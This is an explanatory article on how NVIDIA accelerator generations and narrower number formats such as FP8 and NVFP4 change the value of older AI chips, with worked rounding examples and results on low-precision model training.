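# How chip architecture and number-format changes affect the value of older AI hardware

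## What gives an AI accelerator its value

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs; Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. NVIDIA used to release a new generation every two or three years and now releases one roughly every year. Newer chips are faster, calculate with shorter numbers, carry more memory and work in larger linked groups. An older chip still runs as fast as it did before, but its value relative to the alternatives changes. The size of that change depends on the job and on how value is defined.

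Almost all of the arithmetic in running a language model is matrix multiplication. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in large grids (matrices). To process text, a computer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. In the simplest design, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. NVIDIA's 2017 V100 was its first chip with Tensor Cores, which the company describes as circuits that work on small matrices in a single instruction. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the V100, the basic step multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third, so each step performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

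### Five properties

A chip's peak rate is the highest number of floating-point operations it can do per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, so a peak rate is hard to interpret without its number format.

Memory capacity limits how large a model fits on the chip. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. At 8 bits it takes up 70 GB and just fits. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves from that memory to the arithmetic circuits, 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, treats arithmetic rate, bandwidth and memory size as the three limits on any computation.

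Links to other chips matter because the largest models need many chips at once. NVIDIA's fastest links, called NVLink, join a small group of accelerators known as the scale-up domain, and slower network cables join these groups into a cluster. The domain has eight chips in a standard H100 server and 72 in a GB200 NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA markets as one massive GPU. Networking also adds to the cost of a cluster. The cost model for a training cluster in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, allocates 71% of spending to servers, 19% to the network between them and 10% to energy.

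Power draw has risen from 300 watts for the V100 to as much as 700 for the H100 and 1,400 for the 2025 B300. A data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, so an old chip uses power that a newer one could do more work with. NVIDIA estimates that 40,000 of its newest GPUs, called Rubin, fill a 100-megawatt site. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the power that the rest of the site uses.

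### Training, prefill and decode

In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights after each batch. Running the finished model (inference) has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes all of the user's input. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

Which property sets the pace depends on how often the chip can reuse a weight once it has fetched it from memory. Any step takes at least as long as the larger of these two times:

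- operations ÷ peak rate
- bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

When one H100 runs the 70-billion-weight model, stored at 8 bits, it has to read all 70 GB of weights to produce one token for one user. The reading takes 21 milliseconds, while the 140 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a higher peak rate would not produce the token any sooner. When the same chip processes a 2,000-token prompt, it still reads each weight once but uses it 2,000 times. The arithmetic then takes about 141 milliseconds and the reading still takes 21, so the peak rate becomes the limit.

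*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) groups prefill with training because both process all the tokens of a sequence together and are often limited by arithmetic, while decode is limited by memory. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, reports that decode moves roughly 100 times more bytes per operation than prefill for Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

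Companies that serve models narrow the gap by batching, which means reading the weights once for many users. In theory, about 300 simultaneous users would make the computing time equal to the time spent reading weights in the H100 example. But the chip must also read each user's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Attention, the step that uses the cache, stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The caches also take up memory, and an H100 holding 70 GB of weights has only 10 GB left.

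The H200, released in 2024, helps show how memory affects performance because it has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. In preliminary figures, NVIDIA reported that it ran Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as the H100, though its memory bandwidth was only 1.4 times as high. Much of the rest of the speedup presumably came from the extra memory capacity, which let NVIDIA run batches of 32 instead of 8.

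The rule has exceptions. The design study *SPAD* (2025) used a simulated H100 and found that bandwidth matters more to prefill when the input is very short (for example, 64 tokens) or very long, and that large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit. Training also depends on the links between chips, because the chips in a cluster must keep exchanging their results. Still, IFP treats peak rate per dollar as the most relevant measure for training and memory bandwidth per dollar as the most relevant for inference, which works as a first approximation.

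### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. A few bits hold the exponent, which picks a power of two, and the remaining bits hold the mantissa, which places the number somewhere between that power of two and the next. With sign bit *s*, exponent field *e* and a mantissa field *m* of *k* bits, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m/2^k)

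The bias is a fixed offset that makes room for negative exponents: 15 in FP16, 7 in the FP8 layout below and 1 in FP4. (Numbers very close to zero follow a slightly different rule.) Here is the number 2.7 in each format:

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value stored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 | 10000 | 0101100110 | 2.6992 | 0.03% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0 | 1000 | 011 | 2.75 | 1.9% |
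| FP4 (E2M1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 11% |

The labels in brackets count the exponent and mantissa bits. Designers can divide the same total differently. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced FP8 with the H100, it offered one layout, E4M3, for precision and another, E5M2, for range. BF16, the 16-bit format that developers have used to train many large models, also gives up mantissa bits for a longer exponent. FP4 has so few bits that, apart from the sign, it can represent only eight values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6). As a result, 2.7 and 3.4 both round to 3, and 100 is out of range unless the chip also stores a scale factor.

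Lower precision saves memory and allows faster computation. NVIDIA says FP8 halves the storage of a 16-bit format and doubles the throughput. The doubling requires native support, meaning circuits that multiply directly in FP8.

### The generations since 2017

The table uses NVIDIA's specifications, from those for the V100 to the late-2026 figures for Rubin. Peak rates are in trillions of FLOP/s. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

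| Chip (generation), year | Lowest native floating-point format | FP16 rate | FP8 rate | FP4 rate | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta), 2017 | FP16 | 125 | – | – | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 8 chips, 300 GB/s each |
| A100 (Ampere), 2020 | FP16, BF16 | 312 | – | – | 40 or 80 GB | 1.6 or 2.0 TB/s | 8 or 16 chips, 600 GB/s |
| H100 (Hopper), 2022 | FP8 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8 chips, 900 GB/s |
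| H200 (Hopper), 2024 | FP8 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 8 chips, 900 GB/s |
| B200 (Blackwell), 2025 | FP4 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 chips, 1,800 GB/s |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra), 2025 | FP4 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 chips, 1,800 GB/s |
| Rubin, 2026 | FP4 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 72 chips, 3,000 GB/s |

Manufacturers often quote rates "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros among the weights and can double the quoted figure. The table excludes sparsity, so it lists Rubin at 35,000 in FP4 rather than the 50,000 NVIDIA advertises. At the January 2026 launch, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reported Rubin's memory bandwidth as about 22 TB/s and its link bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s, both higher than NVIDIA now lists. The 72-chip domain applies to the rack versions of Blackwell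 and Rubin; both chips are also available in eight-GPU servers.

Rubin is 32 times faster than a V100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and 280 times faster when each chip uses its lowest-precision format. It has 21 times the memory bandwidth, which governs decode speed. Its memory capacity is 9 times that of the 32 GB V100 and 18 times that of the 16 GB version. Some of the gain comes from more silicon, because a Blackwell chip has two full-sized dies while a Hopper chip has one. Per die, the Blackwell B200 is only about a quarter faster than the Hopper H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

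A newer chip can also be worse than an older one at some tasks. When the V100 came out, the analyst Addison Snell told AIwire (2017) that its raw speed mattered less than its ability to handle both 64-bit scientific work and AI. NVIDIA has since moved away from that versatility. For the B300, it raised the FP4 rate by half by sacrificing speed in older formats, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) explains. A rack of B200s does up to 720 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit integers (INT8), while NVIDIA lists 24 quadrillion for a rack of B300s, so the older chip is the better choice for a model that runs in INT8.

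### Three meanings of value

For a company at the frontier, an old chip has value as long as it can help train the most advanced models. IFP found that recent generations did so for about four years on average. In December 2025, three years after the H100's release, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. IFP expects this period to get shorter now that NVIDIA releases a new generation every year.

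A chip's market price reflects everything a buyer or renter might do with it, including plenty of work far from the frontier. In IFP's figures, an eight-GPU V100 server still rented for a median of $3.76 an hour about eight years after NVIDIA announced the chip.

A government that wants to limit AI, at home or in a rival country, has a third concern, which is what someone could do with the chips and how many they would need. IFP points out that figures for a single chip have limited strategic relevance where buyers can network thousands together. A chip's age alone does not determine its strategic relevance. At the end of 2025, five years after the A100's release, exporters still needed an American licence to ship it to countries of concern, but they did not need one for the V100.

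The H20's value differs across the three meanings. It is a Hopper chip that runs 8-bit operations at about 15% of the H200's rate, which makes it a poor choice for frontier training. It still sold for around $11,500, and IFP considers it highly competitive on price for the kind of inference that depends on memory. The US and Chinese governments have both restricted its sale.

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under American export thresholds, so trade policy drove the hardware change. Industrial policy can have a similar effect, as when Chinese regulators banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Chipmakers make most changes for performance, such as the B300's exchange of INT8 for FP4. They could also alter chips for governance, so that outsiders can check or limit their use, for instance by confirming where a chip is. Even a format that engineers add purely for speed can disrupt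 a rule based on operation counts.

Such rules may set a compute threshold, which limits the total FLOP used to train a model, or, in US export controls, a limit on Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the bit length of the format. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that computing power is convenient to regulate because training any model requires it, more of it tends to bring more capability, and regulators can estimate the amount before training and verify it afterwards. Frontier training is also so expensive that a high threshold does not affect small companies and academic researchers.

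## How narrower number formats make new chips faster

A circuit multiplies two numbers much as a child does long multiplication. With three digits in each number, the child works out nine single-digit products and adds them up. With six digits in each, there are 36. In binary, each product is trivial because every digit is 0 or 1, but the number of products still grows with the square of the length. Patel (2024), in *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*, describes an n-bit multiplier as roughly n repetitions of an n-bit adder. Doubling the length of two numbers therefore doubles the work of adding them and quadruples the work of multiplying them.

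In floating point, only the mantissas need this treatment. The circuit adds the exponents, which takes little hardware, and compares the signs. Wang and Kanwar write in *BFloat16* (2019) that a multiplier's physical size grows with the square of the mantissa's width. That width includes a leading 1 that the format does not store, so *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) gives 11 bits for FP16 and 8 for BF16. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 24. WikiChip squares these widths to get relative sizes of 576 for FP32, 121 for FP16 and 64 for BF16. Wang and Kanwar, who worked on Google's TPUs, give similar ratios for actual silicon, with a BF16 multiplier about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. Squaring the widths gives 16 for FP8 (in the E4M3 layout) and 4 for FP4.

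Smaller multipliers also use less energy, and energy is often the tighter constraint. Patel notes that the H100 runs into its power limit before it reaches its 8-bit peak of about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s.

Shorter numbers are also quicker to move, because the same bandwidth carries twice as many values at half the width. When Google's engineers changed their TPU reference models to use BF16 more widely, the models ran between 4% and 47% faster, with an average of 13.9%. Most of that gain presumably came from moving less data, because the TPU's matrix circuits already multiplied in BF16 even when a program stored its values in FP32.

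Peak rates rise more slowly than the square rule suggests. By that rule, an FP8 multiplier is a quarter of the size of a BF16 one, but the H100 is only twice as fast in FP8. One reason is that each multiplication comes with an addition, and the adder shrinks much less than the multiplier. Another is probably the wiring, since a path that delivers one 16-bit number can deliver only two 8-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, lists the 6-bit format on the company's Blackwell chips at the same speed as 8-bit, so using 6 bits instead of 8 saves memory but no time.

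### From FP32 to NVFP4

Each format in the sequence made numbers cheaper or repaired a problem that an earlier format had caused.

| Format | Smallest and largest positive values | Multiplier size (width squared) | Shared scale factor | Bits per value, with block scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 576 | none | 32 |
| FP16 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 65,504 | 121 | none | 16 |
| BF16 | about 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 64 | none | 16 |
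| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.002 to 448 | 16 | usually one per tensor | 8 |
| MXFP8 (E4M3) | 0.002 to 448, before scaling | 16 | one per 32 values | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 0.5 to 6, before scaling | 4 | one per 32 values | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 0.5 to 6, before scaling | 4 | one per 16 values, plus one per tensor | 4.5 |

FP32 is more precise than neural networks need. FP16 halved the storage and shrank the multiplier by almost four-fifths. The V100's Tensor Cores multiplied in FP16 and added the results in FP32. But FP16 has a narrow range. Training uses gradients to determine how far to adjust each weight, and many gradients are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. Developers worked around this with loss scaling. They multiplied the model's error by a large constant, which enlarged every gradient, then divided the gradients by the same constant before updating the weights.

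BF16 made that workaround mostly unnecessary because its exponent is as long as FP32's, so it covers the same range. Google's engineers had found that neural networks are much more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa. BF16 was close to a drop-in replacement for FP32, and its multiplier was also smaller than FP16's. NVIDIA adopted BF16 in the A100.

FP8 halved the width again and brought the range problem back. The values in different layers of a model differ greatly in size, so developers stored a scale factor with each tensor (a grid of numbers, such as one weight matrix) to bring it into range. A single scale works badly when a tensor contains outliers, because fitting the largest value into range makes the smallest values round to zero. Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) note in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* that some developers who trained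 with one scale per tensor had to leave a few blocks of layers in higher precision. For its V3 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used separate scales for groups of 128 values or squares of 128 × 128, but it had to apply them in software, which takes time.

MXFP8 moved this work into the hardware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, published the specification for the MX (microscaling) formats in 2023, and NVIDIA built support for them into Blackwell. Each block of 32 values shares a scale, which the Tensor Cores apply as they multiply. Because each block only has to cover its own range, Mishra and colleagues could use the more precise E4M3 layout even for gradients, where earlier FP8 methods had used E5M2.

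MXFP4 kept the same blocks and scales but cut each value to four bits, which doubled the arithmetic rate and nearly halved the memory. However, four bits cover very little range, and the scale is coarse. NVFP4 uses smaller blocks and a more precise scale, which makes it more accurate than MXFP4 but no faster on the same chip. Its arithmetic rate doesn't indicate how well large models train in it.

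### How block scaling works

To convert a row of numbers to a 4-bit block format, a program or chip takes these steps:

1. Split the row into blocks of 32 values (MXFP4) or 16 values (NVFP4).
2. Find the largest value in each block, ignoring signs.
3. Divide it by 6, the largest number FP4 can hold. The result is the ideal scale.
4. Round that scale to one the format can store.
5. Divide every value in the block by the scale, and round each result to the nearest FP4 number (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign).
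6. Store the 4-bit results and the scale.

The formats differ most at step 4. MXFP4 stores the scale as an exponent with no mantissa, so the scale can only be a power of two from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. NVFP4 stores the scale as an FP8 number in the E4M3 layout, which has seven values between each power of two and the next.

Suppose a block contains the six values in the table followed by zeros. The largest is 3.3, so the ideal scale is 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55. MXFP4 rounds this up to the next power of two, which is 1. NVFP4 rounds it to the nearest E4M3 value, 0.5625.

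| Original | MXFP4: FP4 number × 1 | Error | NVFP4: FP4 number × 0.5625 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 → 3 | 0.30 | 6 → 3.375 | 0.08 |
| −2.4 | −2 → −2 | 0.40 | −4 → −2.25 | 0.15 |
| 1.7 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 0.20 | 3 → 1.6875 | 0.01 |
| −1.4 | −1.5 → −1.5 | 0.10 | −2 → −1.125 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 1 → 0.5625 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0 → 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 → 0.2813 | 0.08 |
| **Average error** | | **0.20** | | **0.11** |

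NVFP4 roughly halves the average error, although −1.4 and 0.5 happen to be more accurate in MXFP4. With MXFP4's scale of 1, no value in the block is large enough to round to ±4 or ±6, so four of the sixteen codes are unused. This worst case for MXFP4 occurs when the largest value is just above 3 times a power of two. NVFP4 always scales the largest value close to 6. The precision of that value then comes from the 8-bit scale, so at least one value in every sixteen has nearly FP8 accuracy.

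Rounding the scale up corrects the original MX specification, which in effect rounds it down. Rounding down would make the scale 0.5 here, so 3.3 would become 6.6 and the chip would have to clip it to 6. The average error in this block would be a little lower, at 0.175, but Mishra and colleagues had trouble with 8-bit training when they rounded down, and the problem went away when they rounded up.

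Block size matters most when there is an outlier. Suppose the seventeenth value in the row is 20 instead of zero. MXFP4's block of 32 includes it, so the scale for all 32 values rises to 4. Ignoring signs, 3.3 then rounds to 4, while 2.4, 1.7 and 1.4 all round to 2, and 0.5 and 0.2 round to zero. In NVFP4, the outlier falls in the next block, so the first sixteen values keep their scale of 0.5625.

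NVFP4 needs one more scale because E4M3 has much less range than a bare exponent. Before the steps above, the program multiplies the whole tensor by

(6 × 448) ÷ (largest value in the tensor)

where 448 is the largest E4M3 number. This keeps every block's scale within range. The worked example sets this factor to 1, which is correct for a tensor whose largest value is 2,688. Finding the largest value takes an extra pass through memory, so the conversion has a cost.

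The multiplication itself stays cheap. For two blocks *x* and *y*, the Tensor Core computes

scale of *x* × scale of *y* × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₁₆y₁₆)

and so applies the scales once for every 16 products, or every 32 in the MX formats. Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues built a small test chip with a similar scheme for 4-bit integers. Slides published by the National Academies put the extra energy for scaling at 0.8%. The same chip performs 1,024 four-bit operations per cycle, against 512 at eight bits.

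In NVFP4, every 16 values share an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit to each value and brings the total to 4.5 bits. NVIDIA says the format reduces memory use by about 1.8 times compared with FP8 and up to about 3.5 times compared with FP16, slightly less than the 2 and 4 times that 4-bit values would give without scales.

### How much of the speedup comes from the format

Between 2012 and 2023, the speed of NVIDIA's best chip for inference rose from about 4 trillion operations a second to 4,000 trillion. In his Hot Chips keynote *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's Bill Dally split this thousandfold gain into four factors. Number formats contributed about 16×, more complex instructions 12.5×, smaller transistors 2.5× and sparsity 2×. The 16× matches the square rule, since numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8, a factor of four. More complex instructions helped because issuing an instruction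 uses about 20 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication, on Dally's figures, and a Tensor Core spreads that energy over many multiplications.

For the generations since then, NVIDIA's transistor counts make it possible to separate the format from the amount of silicon.

| Chip | Transistors | FP16 rate per billion transistors (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 rate ÷ FP16 rate | FP4 rate ÷ FP16 rate |
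|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 billion | 12.4 | 2 | – |
| B200 | 208 billion | 12.0 | 2 | 4 |
| B300 | 208 billion | 12.0 | 2 | 6 |
| Rubin | 336 billion | 11.9 | 4.4 | 8.75 |

The FP16 rate per transistor has barely changed in three generations. Newer chips are faster at 16-bit work because they have more transistors, and the rest of their speedup comes from narrower formats and the circuits NVIDIA devotes to them. A B200 running FP4 is about five times as fast as an H100 running FP8, which combines a 2.5× general increase in speed with a 2× gain from the narrower format.

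Rubin's speedup is harder to split between the chip and the number format. Rubin is nearly 18 times as fast in FP4 as the H100 is in FP8. It is 4 times as fast as the H100 when both run FP16, which leaves 4.4× for the narrower formats. But it is 8.8 times as fast when both run FP8, which leaves only 2× for the step to FP4. The two calculations disagree because NVIDIA has been giving narrow arithmetic a larger share of the chip. NVIDIA made a smaller shift of the same kind with the B300, which is faster in FP4 than the B200 although both chips support the same formats and have the same number of transistors.

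How much value an older chip loses therefore depends on whether its work moves to the new format. Rubin's peak rate is 1.6 times that of a B200 for a program that stays in 16 bits and 3.5 times for one that moves to FP4. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a practitioner's analysis, guesses that a Rubin rack will run most unmodified workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a B300 rack. NVIDIA claims 3.5 times for training and 5 times for inference with NVFP4, but these are the ratios of its advertised peak rates for Rubin and the B200. Real programs also spend time on memory access and communication, so the lower estimate seems more realistic for a buyer who does not plan to rewrite any software.

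### Formats that newer chips weaken or drop

Chip area is limited, and NVIDIA has given less of it to older formats. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA cut both FP64 (64-bit floating point) and INT8 in the B300, and NVIDIA's specifications confirm both cuts. Where NVIDIA gives no figure for a single chip, the table divides its full-rack figure by 72. Rates are in trillions of operations per second, and the INT8 rates include sparsity.

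| Chip | INT8 | FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 3,958 | 34, or 67 on Tensor Cores |
| B200 | 10,000 | 40 |
| B300 | 333 | 1.4 |

The B300's INT8 rate is a twelfth of the H200's. Even the A100, at 1,248 TOPS in Dally's figures, is almost four times as fast as the B300 at INT8. Rubin's INT8 rate is also low. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin at 250 TOPS without sparsity, about an eighth of the H200's rate on the same basis, and NVIDIA's current specifications omit INT8.

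INT8 was the standard choice for cheap inference. Patel reports that an FP8 multiply-add unit takes 40% to 50% more silicon than an INT8 one, which is a large part of why most dedicated inference chips used INT8 as of early 2024. A company with models already prepared for INT8 can convert them to another format and retest them, or keep running them on A100s, H100s and B200s.

FP64 speed has not risen in the same way. Scientists need FP64 for simulations, such as those of weather and molecules, in which small rounding errors build up. The B300 is nearly useless for this because its FP64 rate is about a forty-eighth of the H200's Tensor Core rate. Rubin brings the ordinary FP64 rate back up to 33 trillion FLOP/s, about the same as Hopper's. For matrix arithmetic, NVIDIA now emulates FP64 by making several passes over the low-precision Tensor Cores and combining the results. NVIDIA lists 200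 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin with this method, compared with 67 trillion for Hopper's dedicated circuits.

Emulation does not help simulations that do little matrix multiplication. NVIDIA argues that memory speed usually limits these simulations, and it projects that they will run faster on Rubin even though the raw FP64 rate has not improved. So a laboratory has a strong reason to keep its Hopper chips instead of buying B300s, but a much weaker reason to keep them instead of buying Rubin chips.

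### Why formats cannot keep getting narrower

FP16 has 65,536 codes, FP8 has 256 and FP4 has 16, including two for zero. Within a format's normal range, the worst rounding error is about 0.05% in FP16, 6% in FP8 and 20% in FP4. A 2-bit format would have four codes, with one bit for the sign and one to choose between two sizes.

Meanwhile, the savings shrink as formats get narrower. On the width-squared measure, moving from FP32 to FP16 cuts the multiplier from 576 units to 121, while moving from FP8 to FP4 cuts it from 16 to 4. By that point the multiplier is a minor part of the circuit. Patel concludes that with few bits "products are cheap while accumulation is expensive." To add two floating-point numbers, a chip has to compare their exponents, shift one mantissa to line up with the other, add, shift again and round.

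The chip cannot add up the products, a step called accumulation, in the same narrow format. One matrix multiplication in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, adds up 12,288 products for every number it outputs. Suppose each product equals 1 and the chip keeps the running total in E4M3, an FP8 format. Once the total reaches 16, the next number the format can represent is 18, so the chip rounds 17 back down to 16. The total stays there for the remaining 12,272 additions. In FP4 it would stick at 4. FP32 can count past 16 million before this happens, so NVIDIA's Tensor Cores multiply in FP4 and output the sum in FP32. Even multiplying in a 2-bit format would still require a wide adder. Patel says that Hopper's FP8 accumulation is somewhat less precise than FP32.

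Scale factors also reduce the memory savings. With NVFP4's blocks of 16, going from four-bit to two-bit values would cut storage from 4.5 bits per value to 2.5, a factor of 1.8. If two-bit values needed blocks of eight to stay accurate, storage would fall only to 3 bits per value, a factor of 1.5.

Narrower formats do little to speed up the parts of a model that do not multiply matrices. One example is softmax, a step in attention that computes many exponentials on circuits separate from those that multiply matrices. Between Hopper and the B200, the peak matrix rate in each chip's narrowest format rose fivefold, while the rate for exponentials rose only from 4.5 trillion to 5 trillion a second. NVIDIA says softmax can become a bottleneck for models with long inputs, and it doubled the exponential rate in the B300.

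NVIDIA has proposed storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and generally reduces rounding error. But adding two numbers stored this way takes a lot of circuitry, and addition already needs more than multiplication does. Patel found in 2024 that several other alternative formats had yet to reach commercial scale.

NVIDIA can still raise the FP4 rate by devoting more chip area to it, as it did with the B300 and Rubin. Halving the width of the number format again would probably raise speed by much less than the doubling that FP8 and FP4 each brought. The B200 already multiplies in FP4, so it has less to lose from the next format than the H100 had when Blackwell arrived.

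## How well large models train in eight and four bits

A new number format lowers an older chip's value for training only if large models still learn well in it. By late 2026, developers had pretrained models with hundreds of billions of weights in both FP8 and FP4. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. FP8 needs few precautions, but FP4 works only if part of the model stays in higher precision. In measurements on the same chip, FP4 training was about 20% faster than FP8 training, compared with the 100% expected from peak rates.

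### What a narrow format changes in training

Training a model takes three matrix multiplications for every one needed to run it. The forward multiplication, which running the model also requires, produces a layer's output. The program then compares the model's prediction with the real text and works backwards through the layers, doing two more multiplications for each. One computes the gradient for the activations, the values that flow between layers, which the program passes to the previous layer. The other computes the weight gradient, which the program uses to adjust the layer's weights. All three multiplications are the same size, so training takes about six operations per weight per token, compared with two for running the model.

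To train in FP8 or FP4, the program converts the inputs of matrix multiplications to the narrow format. It still keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32, because otherwise most updates would be lost to rounding. For example, the nearest FP4 values to 3 are 2 and 4, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 3 would leave it at 3. In the master copy, such updates add up until the rounded weight changes.

Researchers judge the result partly by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Perplexity is the same measure on an exponential scale. They also compare scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which are noisier but closer to what users care about.

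### Eight-bit training

Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, once in BF16 and once in MXFP8. Perplexity differed by less than 0.50% throughout. Scores also matched on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on nine reasoning tests. The MXFP8 run used the format for the weight multiplications in every transformer block, the model's repeating unit. The input and output layers stayed in 16 bits, and the parts of attention that multiply activations by each other also stayed in higher precision.

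The test ran on 3,072 Hopper GPUs, which have no MXFP8 circuits, so the program rounded each value to MXFP8 and converted it back to BF16 before multiplying. Because this reproduces the rounding errors but saves no time, the experiment is good evidence about accuracy but not speed. In shorter runs by the same researchers, gradients in the E5M2 layout worked fine for a model with 843 million weights but made an 8-billion-weight model substantially worse.

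Developers had already used FP8 without MX scaling for much larger models. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-weight V3 in FP8 on Hopper chips, and Meta used FP8 for Llama 4. FP8 is appealing partly because it saves memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the saving for DeepSeek-V3 at about 16 GB of activations per GPU, a fifth of an H100's memory.

In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) trained nearly a thousand small language models in various combinations of MX formats. Every combination eventually became unstable, especially in larger models and longer runs. The gradients grew out of control, and then the loss jumped.

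Anand and Su traced one cause to normalisation layers, which rescale the values between other layers and whose weights cluster tightly around 1. If all 32 weights in a block lie between 0.88 and 0.99, the original MX rule gives a scale of 2⁻⁹, which turns 0.88 into 451 and 0.99 into 507. Both exceed E4M3's maximum of 448, so the conversion clamps every weight in the block to 448, which stands for 0.875, and the differences between them are lost. Anand and Su tried doubling the scale, which prevents the clamping, but it made little difference. One likely reason is that the block would still have only three distinct values: 0.875, 0.9375 and 1.

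Keeping activations in BF16, or using the narrow format only for the forward multiplication, made training stable. The timing of a fix also mattered. One small test network reliably failed at around step 5,100. Switching it to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it.

These failures don't contradict the good result at 8 billion weights, because Mishra and colleagues converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications to MXFP8, not the normalisation weights.

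### A recipe for NVFP4

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares NVFP4 with FP8 in a model with 12 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. For most of the run, the loss was less than 1% higher in NVFP4. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the program shrinks its updates to let the model settle. The test scores were close:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
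| MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

NVFP4 scored lower on both coding tests. NVIDIA suspects noise, because the MBPP+ score fell at the last measurement. With only one long run per format, it is hard to tell whether noise explains the gap.

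NVIDIA needed four precautions, and the loss got worse when it removed any of them. The first was to leave 16% of the linear layers (the ones that multiply by weights) in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. Training diverged when every linear layer used FP4, because the last few need more range and finer steps than FP4 has. Fewer BF16 layers would probably have been enough, since training also remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

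The second precaution reduces the effect of outliers. Before computing weight gradients, the program applies a random Hadamard transform, which mixes each group of 16 values by adding and subtracting them. A four-value version would turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, so a single large number no longer determines the scale for its neighbours. The program transforms both inputs the same way, so the transforms cancel out in the multiplication.

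The third is stochastic rounding of gradients. A value of 2.25 has a 75% chance of rounding to 2 and a 25% chance of rounding to 3, so the average result is still 2.25. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and that error could build up over many steps.

Finally, the weights share scales in 16 × 16 squares instead of rows of 16. The forward pass reads a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass reads it along its columns, so with one-dimensional blocks the same weight could round to two different values. The gradients would then be for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

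NVIDIA later trained 8-billion-weight models on 1 trillion tokens and found the same pattern. Models trained entirely in NVFP4 diverged, but a Llama 3 model with its last four transformer layers in BF16 scored 45.64 on MMLU, against 45.98 for BF16. On a second dataset, it scored 52.83, against 52.73 for BF16.

### Large models pretrained in FP4

In March 2026, *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) could still cite only a rumour that OpenAI had trained its GPT-OSS-120B model in FP4. NVIDIA has since documented two large models of its own, both mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token.

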